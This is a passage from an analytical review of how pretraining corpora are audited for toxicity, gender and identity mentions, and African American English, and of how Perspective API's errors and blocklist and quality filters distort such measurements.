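The score at which a document counts as toxic varies between studies, as do the scoring tools. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), which describes a large Chinese corpus, sets the cut-off at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on a reading of examples. About 97.4 percent of the texts scored 0, so at most about 2.6 percent could count as toxic.

| Audit | Corpus | Tool | A document counts if | Share |
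|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | OpenWebText | Perspective API | its score is at least 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Elazar and colleagues | OpenWebText | Sentence classifier | any sentence is toxic | 16.5% |
| Elazar and colleagues | C4 | Sentence classifier | any sentence is toxic | 5.75% |
| Elazar and colleagues | C4 | Word list | any term matches | 0.01% |
| Mendu and colleagues | C4 | GPT-4o with instructions | it promotes any of five harms | 2.1% |
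| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | GPT-4o with instructions | it promotes any of five harms | 4.1% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | HateSonar | the tool labels it hate speech | 4.0% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Word list | at least three terms match | 6.4% |
| *Llama 2* | Meta's English data | HateBERT | its lines average at least 0.5 | 0.2% |
| *ChineseWebText 2.0* | Chinese web text | Toxicity classifier | its score is above 0.99 | at most 2.6% |

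Some matching figures are coincidences. OpenWebText and C4 are both listed at 2.1 percent, but OpenWebText's figure covers rude or disrespectful text, while C4's covers mostly pornography, crime, misinformation and self-harm. Comparisons within one study are safer because they apply the same method to each corpus. Elazar and colleagues found C4 less toxic than OpenWebText with both of their methods, and Mendu and colleagues found it less toxic than Common Crawl. Even within one study, a corpus of longer documents will look more toxic if one toxic sentence is enough to count a whole document as toxic.

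Perspective may have scored only the start of each OpenWebText document. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 which found that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly a short paragraph, a limit missing from its documentation. It is unclear whether the version used in 2020 had the same limit. If it did, the 2.1 percent figure for OpenWebText is the share of documents with a toxic opening, and leaves out those that were toxic only further down.

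### How Perspective API learned to score text

Jigsaw designed Perspective to help websites keep abuse from driving people out of discussions, not to audit web pages. According to Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, the project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. A site sends Perspective a comment, gets back a score, and decides what to do with the comment. It might warn the commenter or show the worst comments to a human moderator first. A false alarm in this setting takes a few seconds of a moderator's time.

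Perspective was also trained on comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw and Google Research built a new version in two stages. They first trained a model to fill in missing stretches of text, using an equal mix of web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million examples that people had labelled for toxicity. These examples came from texts that clients had sent to Perspective. Most were in English, and some were translated. The model reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings, emojis and mixed languages.

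Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the instructions to the people labelling comments required only one of the two. They question whether abuse drives people away, since one experiment found that people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

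### False alarms on identity terms and dialect

Soon after Perspective's launch in 2017, users noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements about identity, such as "I am a gay black woman" (Fortune, 2017). Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the training comments mentioning race, religion or gender had been labelled toxic, because people often used those words in attacks. The classifier therefore learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, which could happen even if each comment was labelled correctly. In slides from 2019, Jigsaw showed that a "naively trained" model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." a toxicity score of 0.82.

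Jigsaw itself reported this problem, held a public competition to reduce it, and added training examples to counter it. Later versions of its scoring tool probably improved. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2023, prompts containing "black" or "white" were prominent among those that changed from toxic to non-toxic.

The bias against African American English is harder to correct because it doesn't depend on a short list of words. *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, a VentureBeat article, describes Allen Institute research in which toxicity detectors still disproportionately flagged text by Black people after the best available corrections. Perspective's bias could come from who labelled the comments, what they were told to do or which comments they saw, but Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw has not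 published enough about the labelling for outsiders to find out.

Perspective also scores some toxic text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. In German, the main error is overestimation. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. The paper also cites research in which replacing words with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's score.

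Such errors can make a corpus audit show differences between groups where none exist. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages in general and 5 percent of harmless pages in African American English. An audit using it would then report that a harmless collection in African American English was five times as toxic as a harmless general collection.

### How errors change the measured rate

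Even a small error rate can ruin an estimate of something rare. Two properties of a classifier matter here. Its sensitivity is the share of toxic documents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless documents that it leaves alone. If p is the true rate of toxic documents, the measured rate m is

m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the toxic documents that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

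p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The 2.1 percent measured for OpenWebText equals 21,000 flagged documents per million. The true sensitivity and specificity for that corpus are unknown, so the values below are only illustrations, with the sensitivity fixed at 0.8.

| Specificity | True rate | False alarms among the 21,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.6% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.4% | about 9,900 |
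| 0.98 | 0.13% | about 20,000 |

Lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the estimate by a factor of eleven. Sensitivity has much less effect. With a specificity of 0.99, lowering the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the estimate only from 1.4 to 1.9 percent.

The correction also affects comparisons between corpora. Gehman and colleagues found that the rate of toxic text was twice as high in WebText as in OpenWebText. If Perspective had a specificity of 0.99 on both, the true ratio would be three to one, and at 0.98 it would be more than twenty to one. WebText would still be the more toxic corpus in either case, provided that Perspective's error rates were the same for both.

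The error rates from a published test cannot simply be applied to OpenWebText. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had released for evaluating moderation tools, 522 of them toxic. Perspective caught 55 percent of the toxic texts, and 82 percent of the texts it flagged were toxic. These figures imply a specificity of about 0.95. With these values, the formula gives OpenWebText a toxic share of about −7 percent, which is impossible.

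The test's harmless texts are probably much harder to classify than ordinary web pages. A sentence condemning racism is more likely to be wrongly flagged as toxic than a page about plumbing. Perspective flagged 2.1 percent of OpenWebText documents. Its specificity there must have been at least about 0.98, since a lower value would have produced more false alarms than that. To measure it properly, researchers would need to label documents from the corpus itself. Estimating a specificity near 0.99 to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 harmless documents, whereas Gehman and colleagues checked only 100 documents.

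Because toxic text is rare, a single score may also overstate the chance that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues report, citing Jigsaw's documentation, that the scores were adjusted to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose the scores are correct probabilities for that dataset. In a corpus where only 2 percent of texts are toxic, a score of 0.5 would then mean a 2 percent chance that a text is toxic, by Bayes' rule, and a score of 0.9 would mean about 16 percent.

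### How silent updates changed published rankings

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every update. Users could not choose an older version, so the same text could get different scores in different years.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring texts from earlier studies. They found that the number of toxic prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* fell by nearly half. Roughly 25,000 full sentences had scored above 0.75 in 2020, but only about 5,200 of them still did in February 2023.

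Some of the old scores were plainly wrong. In 2020, Perspective gave 0.87 to the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that". By 2023 these scores had fallen to 0.01 and 0.11. A much smaller group of 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and the scores changed most for prompts with vulgar compound words that the older version had missed.

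Improved scores still cause problems when researchers mix them with old ones. The benchmark by Liang and colleagues ranks models by the share of their answers that Perspective rates as toxic, and its organisers had added models at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which shifted the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place on the same answers. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the benchmark could still distinguish the best models from the worst, but small differences in the middle of the ranking meant little.

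The same problem affects research on making models less toxic. Researchers often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers and scored only their own method themselves. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a new method could look better just because it was tested later.

### The closure of Perspective and what might replace it

Perspective API is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another one. The service had become important beyond comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help test their models and reduce harmful training data.

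Hartmann and colleagues, in a paper first posted in April 2026, found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 examined Perspective itself.

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious objection is that researchers used the same tool, Perspective, at several stages. If the filter mistakes a dialect for abuse, the model has less of that dialect to learn from and writes less of it. Perspective then gives the model a lower toxicity score, so the evaluation repeats the filter's mistake and can't reveal it. This argument is persuasive, although Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the size of the effect. They also warn that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so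 much about it, so rival tools are not necessarily better.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the audit of OpenWebText that relied on it, even with the tool's current version. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, all collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. But the archive covers mainly test sets and labelled collections, and it includes no complete pretraining corpus.

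Several existing tools could take over some of the work, and Hartmann and colleagues object to all of them:

- Detoxify is free and open, so researchers can keep using a fixed version. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and their own documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free to use, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which would repeat the problem of silent updates.
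- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition of harm explicit, but each research team can write its own, and their results will then not be comparable.

Mendu and colleagues offer two more tools. One is a set of instructions for GPT-4o, and the other is HarmFormer, a smaller open model trained on the resulting labels. On OpenAI's test texts, both did better than Perspective on F1, a common measure that combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are really toxic. But the published results imply that Perspective wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the harmless texts, GPT-4o 16 percent and HarmFormer 21 percent. The newer tools catch far more abuse, which is valuable in a filter, but they can still be worse for counting toxic texts in a corpus that is almost entirely harmless, because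 false alarms could make up most of the count. HarmFormer also learned whatever mistakes GPT-4o made, and its best test result comes from data that GPT-4o had labelled.

Hartmann and colleagues would prefer a set of classifiers that researchers own and run. They list ten requirements, including fixed versions, separate tests for each language, open training data, and funding from more than one source. They want scores to show how much people disagree about a text, and they want affected communities to help define toxicity. They cite as a precedent Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

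They acknowledge two difficulties with this plan. It requires collecting more personal data, because they want the classifiers to consider who is speaking to whom and the backgrounds of the people who label texts to be public. Nobody has found lasting funding for it either, and the paper does not estimate the cost. Corpus audits would also often lack the context they ask for, because a page in Common Crawl often has no known author or audience.

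A single figure for toxicity also hides disagreement among readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that tuning classifiers to individual users improved accuracy by 86 percent on average. If people differ that much, a corpus has no single toxic share. An audit could instead report a range, though none of the audits above does. For example, it could give the share of documents that at least a quarter of readers would call toxic and the share that at least three quarters would.

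## Who is mentioned and whose English is included

Researchers count words to measure who is mentioned in a corpus and use dialect classifiers as a clue to who wrote it. In the corpora counted so far, "he" appears in roughly two to four times as many documents as "she", and African American English probably makes up well under 1 percent of documents. Both methods make large errors, and neither measures how texts portray a group.

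### Pronouns

The simplest method is to count the documents that contain "she", "he", "they" or related forms. Meta used it on the English training data of its Llama 2 models. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), also from Meta, applies it to 642 million documents from Common Crawl and to three smaller sources: OpenWebText2 (a successor to OpenWebText), English Wikipedia and the technology news site Hacker News. The paper also quotes earlier figures for PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

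| Corpus | "She" forms | "He" forms | "They" forms | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.6% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 1.8 |
| OpenWebText2 | 23.6% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 39.5% | 33.9% | 2.7 |
| Hacker News | 7.2% | 27.3% | 59.9% | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 training data | 21.4% | 38.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |
| PaLM training data | 14% | 30% | 41% | 2.1 |

*Llama 2* gives its figures as shares of the 75 percent of documents that contain any of these pronouns. The table shows them converted to shares of all documents.

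The "they" column reveals little about non-binary people, because most uses of the word are plural. *The Pile* leaves "they" out of its gender analysis because the singular uses would have to be separated from the plural ones.

Counting documents rather than words probably understates the imbalance. A novel with 5,000 uses of "he" and one of "she" counts once for each pronoun. In a corpus of long documents, the ratio will therefore tend towards one even if "he" is far more common.

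Pronoun counts are also an unreliable measure of who is mentioned. In an invented example, a page of a driving manual reads, "Every learner should adjust his mirrors before he starts the engine," and a news page reads, "Grace Mensah won the by-election on Thursday. Mensah, a surgeon, beat six other candidates." Counting pronouns would give one page with "he" and none with "she", although the only actual person on either page is a woman.

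Looking up names avoids both mistakes but covers mainly well-known people. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikidata count, women make up about 21 percent of mentions. If nearly all the others are men, men are mentioned almost four times as often as women, a much wider gap than the pronoun ratio of 1.8 in Common Crawl. The two figures use different units, so they need not match, but people famous enough for a Wikidata entry may also be more heavily male than the people web pages mention in general.

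### Nationality, religion and ethnic group

For other traits, both Meta studies used HolisticBias, a list of roughly 600 American English terms in 13 categories. According to *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), the list's makers brainstormed terms and then invited people from the groups concerned to add more. *Llama 2* reports only five of the categories, omitting disability and age, among others.

Meta lists "American" at 69.4 percent, but this is a share of the documents that contain any nationality term, and only 14.8 percent of documents do. "American" therefore appears in about 10 percent of all documents, and "Indian" and "Chinese" each appear in about 2.4 percent. Converted the same way, the figures for religious terms are 2.6 percent for "Christian", 1.2 percent for "Catholic" and 1.0 percent for "Jewish". Meta concluded that the data has a Western skew.

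Many terms on the list have other meanings. Meta removed "white", "black" and "straight" from its rankings for this reason, but apparently not from the category totals. Terms for sexual orientation supposedly appear in 6.7 percent of documents, more than terms for gender and sex (5.9 percent). Yet the five terms in the ranking, which include "gay" and "lesbian", account for at most 30 percent of those documents. Most of the rest probably contain "straight", as in "straight ahead".

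Esiobu and colleagues kept the ambiguous terms and warned readers about them. In their Common Crawl data, "white" (8.7 percent of documents) and "black" (7.7 percent) are the most frequent terms for race, and "old" (14.5 percent) is the most frequent term for age. "Elderly", which nearly always describes people, appears in only 1.0 percent of documents.

A high count can also mean that writers treat a group as unusual. "Female" appears in more Common Crawl documents than "male" (3.5 against 2.7 percent), although "she" appears in far fewer than "he". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers use "female" to mark exceptions to an assumed male default, as in "female surgeon". The same habit may explain why the top five terms for sexual orientation in *Llama 2* all refer to LGBTQ+ people, since writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual.

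Word counts are an even weaker measure of how often people who belong to several groups are mentioned. If a page contains both "Black" and "disabled", the words may describe the same person or two different people, and counting each word separately cannot distinguish these cases.

### The words that surround a group

Zhang and colleagues recommend a standard measure of stereotypical association, pointwise mutual information:

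PMI(g, t) = log [ P(g, t) / ( P(g) · P(t) ) ]

P(g, t) is the probability that group word g and trait word t occur together, and P(g) and P(t) are their separate probabilities. Suppose that "she" accounts for 30 percent of the group words and "nurse" for 1 percent of the trait words. If the two were unrelated, they would make up 0.3 percent of all pairs, and the PMI would be zero. If they make up 0.6 percent instead, the PMI is log 2, a positive value that indicates an association.

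*The Pile* applied a related method to its own text. It measured how much more often each adjective and adverb shared a sentence with "he" than with "she", and weighted the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. "Military", "criminal" and "offensive" leaned strongly towards "he", while "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" leaned towards "she". The average sentiment of the surrounding words (how positive or negative they are) hardly differed between the sexes.

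For race, they searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", which excludes most uses of "black" and "white" as colours. The four words most strongly associated with "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary", and the surrounding words had a lower average sentiment than those for any other racial group. But "unarmed" probably comes largely from reports of police shootings, and "civil" from "civil rights". Text that condemns violence against Black people can lower the sentiment score as much as text that insults them. Sentiment was negative for every racial group, which the makers attribute to news reports that describe suspects by race.

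The best-known word associations come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and they describe the model's output rather than its training data. OpenAI gave GPT-3 prompts such as "She was very", generated 800 short texts for each, and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" and "gorgeous" were among the words most skewed towards women. The words for men were more varied and included "large" and "lazy". "Violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The words around "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five of the seven model sizes tested.

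OpenAI also tested 388 occupations with prompts such as "The detective was a". GPT-3 gave a higher probability to a male word than to a female one for 83 percent of them. The average log ratio of female to male probability was −1.11 with no adjective, −1.15 when the prompt described the person as incompetent, and −2.14 when it described the person as competent. If these are natural logarithms, a male word was typically about 3 times as likely as a female word in the first two cases and 8.5 times as likely in the third.

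The paper attributes such results to stereotypes in the training data but includes no word counts from that data. The low sentiment around "Black" in both GPT-3's output and The Pile fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence because GPT-3 was not trained on The Pile and both studies have the same difficulty with texts about injustice.

A single commercial genre can dominate the associations found in a corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) examined FineWeb, a newer corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in the texts under study but rare elsewhere. "Man" and "christian" were overrepresented, but most associations with gender, religion and age were weak. The strongest were between religion and dating. "Dating" scored 0.21 with "jewish", 0.19 with "christian" and 0.16 with "muslim", but only 0.01 with "atheist".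 These figures presumably reflect advertising for dating sites more than opinions of Jews or Christians. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value, the associations were closer to those of a textbook, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

### African American English in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured the amount of African American English in 12 mainly English corpora. They used an existing classifier trained on tweets, with each writer's likely background estimated from location. The classifier gives a text a probability for each of several varieties of English, and the researchers extracted the documents for which African American English was the most probable variety. They analysed eight corpora in full and took samples of 250 gigabytes from the four largest.

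| Corpus | Documents examined | Share classed as African American English |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 38 million | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 238 million | 0.02% |
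| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

For two of the sampled corpora, the shares calculated from the published document counts (0.39 percent for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13 percent for Olmo-mix) are higher than the published percentages. The paper does not explain the difference, but even the higher shares are small.

Deas and colleagues conclude that African American English is underrepresented compared with the American population. The size of the shortfall depends on how often its speakers write in it, which the study did not measure. About 14 percent of Americans are Black. If they wrote 14 percent of American web pages and used the dialect on a tenth of their pages, it would appear on 1.4 percent of all American web pages, more than ten times its share of Dolma. If they used it on 1 percent of their pages, the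 expected share would be 0.14 percent, close to Dolma's. The shares in FineWeb-Edu and the first RedPajama are far below both estimates.

The classifier's errors add to the uncertainty. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics or language technology judged 1,054 of the texts extracted from C4 and often found no features of the dialect.

| Classifier's probability | C4 documents | Share in which judges found the dialect |
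|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The judges confirmed fewer texts as the classifier's confidence rose. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which the classifier had apparently learned to associate with Black Twitter users. Others were in different varieties of English, including Hawaiian Creole.

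About 42 percent of the documents in the five bands contained African American English, after weighting each band by its size. But these bands hold only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents that the study counted as African American English in C4. The judges saw none of the other 220,000, for which the classifier's probability was below 0.5. No one checked how much African American English the classifier had missed either, so the true share could be higher or lower than the published one.

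### Authenticity and stereotype

The judges thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they had found the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be by a human at all, and others were forum posts or corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect, such as an advertisement telling readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The judges mostly agreed on whether a text was likely to be by a native speaker, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

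The judges considered 28.9 percent of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and thought that 24.5 percent reinforced stereotypes. These figures are much less certain. Kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, so the judges agreed about stereotypes no more often than they would have by chance. Deas and colleagues deliberately defined both terms loosely because they wanted personal views. Each pair of judges also shared only about 14 texts for these two questions, too few to measure their agreement well. These native speakers objected to many of the texts, but a different panel could have arrived at very different percentages.

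Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12 percent of the C4 documents classed as African American English shared a string of at least eight tokens with a hip hop lyric. Deas and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because their lyrics collection was incomplete and spellings vary. The figure could also be too high, since eight tokens are about six words and some everyday phrases are that long. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from them would poorly reflect how its speakers talk to a doctor or ask a chatbot for help.

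### How quality filters scored the dialect

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on two sets of documents from RedPajama-v2. One set contained documents to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American English. The other contained documents with a probability of at least 0.8 of being White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the variety common in schools and news. Thirteen filters gave the African American English set lower average scores, so they are more likely to remove those documents. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

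This comparison has a serious weakness, because many documents in the African American English set may not be in that dialect. Among the C4 texts rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, the judges had found it in less than a third. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters scored many lists of keywords and artists' names, which a good filter should reject whoever wrote them. The documents in the set were also shorter on average, and some filters may give shorter documents lower scores.

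A second test used texts of known origin: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. This is encouraging because the conversations are the closest to everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare online. The test included no conversations, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English, so it compares the filters' scores across genres rather than dialects.

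*The FineWeb Datasets* provides better evidence that filtering affects the dialect. It compares models of the same design trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb models were better at predicting tweets in African American English, but also posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content. Selecting for educational value seems to have moved the FineWeb-Edu models away from informal English in general, including the dialect and the abuse.

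### Why a larger share would not repair the portrayal

The simplest remedy, adding more documents that the classifier labels as African American English, would also teach the model a caricature of the dialect. If a developer added 1,000 such documents from C4, then at the rates the judges found, about 420 would contain the dialect and only about 205 would seem to be by native speakers. The other 215 or so containing the dialect would be imitations or machine-made text.

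Deas and colleagues also caution that collecting more text without consent increases the risk to its writers' privacy. They distinguish understanding a dialect from writing in it, and cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. They recommend choosing sources together with speakers of the dialect, especially for models meant for medicine or law.

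The source of a text often reveals more about its writers than their wording does. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) lists the origin of every collection in a corpus of 36 billion Dutch tokens. More than 60 percent comes from councils, ministries, parliament and the courts, so much of its Dutch is the language of officials. Another 17 percent consists of YouTube transcripts, which the team included partly for the diversity of their speakers. These transcripts were machine-translated from English and Spanish, so they add a wider range of people and topics but not the Dutch that ordinary people speak.

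### Equal shares, population shares or better portrayal

Researchers disagree about what the counts should be compared with. In the Common Crawl data of Esiobu and colleagues, "jewish" appears in 1.35 percent of documents and "muslim" in 1.15 percent, which is nearly balanced if the two groups should have equal shares. Compared with the world population, which has more than a hundred Muslims for every Jew, "jewish" is heavily overrepresented. But Jews outnumber Muslims in the United States, so "muslim" appears more often than expected from the US population.

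The case for equal shares is that a model needs enough examples of each group. *Llama 2* suggests that a model trained on fewer documents with "she" may learn less about the contexts in which the word appears. But this argument concerns the number of examples as much as their share. The 0.12 percent of Dolma classed as African American English amounts to 3.1 million documents, while FineWeb-Edu has about 16,000 such documents. Even if population shares seemed fair, they would give a model too few examples of small groups when the corpus is small.

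Others think the main harm lies in how texts portray people, which counting misses. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a large Nvidia and Microsoft model, acknowledges that counts of neighbouring words ignore sentiment and context. For example, each occupation in WinoBias, the test set for job stereotypes, appears equally often with "he" and "she", so Zhang and colleagues calculate a PMI of zero for every pair. Yet half of its sentences are deliberately stereotypical, with the pronoun referring to the worker whose job fits the stereotype.

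Esiobu and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether term counts predict a model's behaviour. For gender, race, religion and age, they compared how unevenly terms appeared in their corpora with the bias that earlier researchers had measured in two chatbots. They found no strong relation, but four categories are too few to reveal one reliably, and the chatbots were trained on different text.

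## What filtering removes

A group can be rare in a corpus because it is rare on the web or because a filter removed its pages. Comparing the text before and after filtering can tell these apart. Suppose a group's documents make up a share s of the text before filtering. If the filter removes a fraction g of the group's documents and a fraction r of all documents, the group's new share is

s′ = s × (1 − g) / (1 − r)

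Filtering reduces a group's share of the training data only if it removes that group's documents at an above-average rate. A filter that removes 40 percent of every group's documents leaves all the shares unchanged.

### C4 with and without its blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4, the cleaned portion of Common Crawl, from the April 2019 crawl, once with its blocklist and once without. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes slurs as well as ordinary words such as "sex". It cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 7.6 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

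Google's patent archive supplied more text to the finished corpus than any other website. Other large sources included Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Al Jazeera and scientific publishers. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of those patents are probably machine translations.

Dodge and colleagues estimated where the pages came from by looking up the server locations of 175,000 random pages. The United States had 51.3 percent of them. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 percent, Pakistan 0.06 percent and Nigeria 0.03 percent (about 27 pages), although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. But this method counts a Nigerian newspaper that rents a server in Virginia as American. There are also no matching figures for the unfiltered crawl, so we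 can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from filtering.

The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the documents that the blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care, and some contained hate speech.

For identity terms, Dodge and colleagues published pointwise mutual information rather than removal rates. A higher value means the blocklist removed a larger share of the documents containing the term. Among 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, terms for sexual orientation such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" had the highest values. In a small sample of removed documents, the researchers judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual,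 and so not the kind the list was meant to catch. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 documents per term, which would give a margin of error of more than ten points.

The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32 percent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those it labelled White-aligned English and 7.2 percent of the rest. By the formula above, African American English fell from about 0.11 percent of documents, already a very small share, to 0.07 percent.

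The 42 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. Native speakers' checks for *Data Caricatures* showed that dialect classifiers mislabel many C4 texts. Some of the removed documents may have been mislabelled pornographic spam, and others may have contained a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed but the list bans regardless of who uses it.

Dodge and colleagues also examined how the remaining text portrays two groups. Of the positive and negative words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2 percent were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap of 7.5 points shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 points with two other word lists. It also varied by source. In the *New York Times*, the shares were 74.0 percent for "Jewish" and 69.5 percent for "Arab", while in Al Jazeera they were 42.5 and 42.8 percent. A filter that changes the mix of sources could therefore change how a corpus portrays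 a group even if the number of mentions stays the same.

### A quality filter applied to school newspapers

Researchers can read a blocklist directly, but they have to infer a quality filter's criteria from its scores because the filter learns them from examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. This simple classifier uses words and pairs of words to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Its score is the estimated probability that a text is "high quality", and OpenAI used such scores to decide how likely a page was to enter the corpus.

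The researchers scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this because they belong to one genre and each school's location can be matched to census data. In an analysis of 968 of the schools, articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools and from urban areas with more graduates and more expensive homes.

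Each effect was small on its own, but they add up. Doubling local home values, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point. The estimates predict a score 13 points higher for a school in a wholly urban county than for one in a wholly rural county if the urban school has eight times as many students, nearby homes cost four times as much, and 60 percent of local adults have degrees rather than 20 percent. But all these factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

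The filter's scores depended much more on an article's topic. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The analysis of schools did not control for topic, so students at wealthier schools may have scored higher because their style is closer to Wikipedia's or because they write about elections more often.

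In a further analysis, Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the county's 2016 presidential vote. A vote share ten points higher was associated with a score 1.1 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. Voting, wealth and rural location overlap too much for the study to separate their effects, but the researchers consider wealth and geography the more likely explanation. When they instead added the racial make-up of each school, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

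The filter's scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Essays from an English test averaged 0.74 if they were about advertising and 0.05 if they were about guided tours. The examiners' grades correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12). Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

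### Ten filters and 10 million websites

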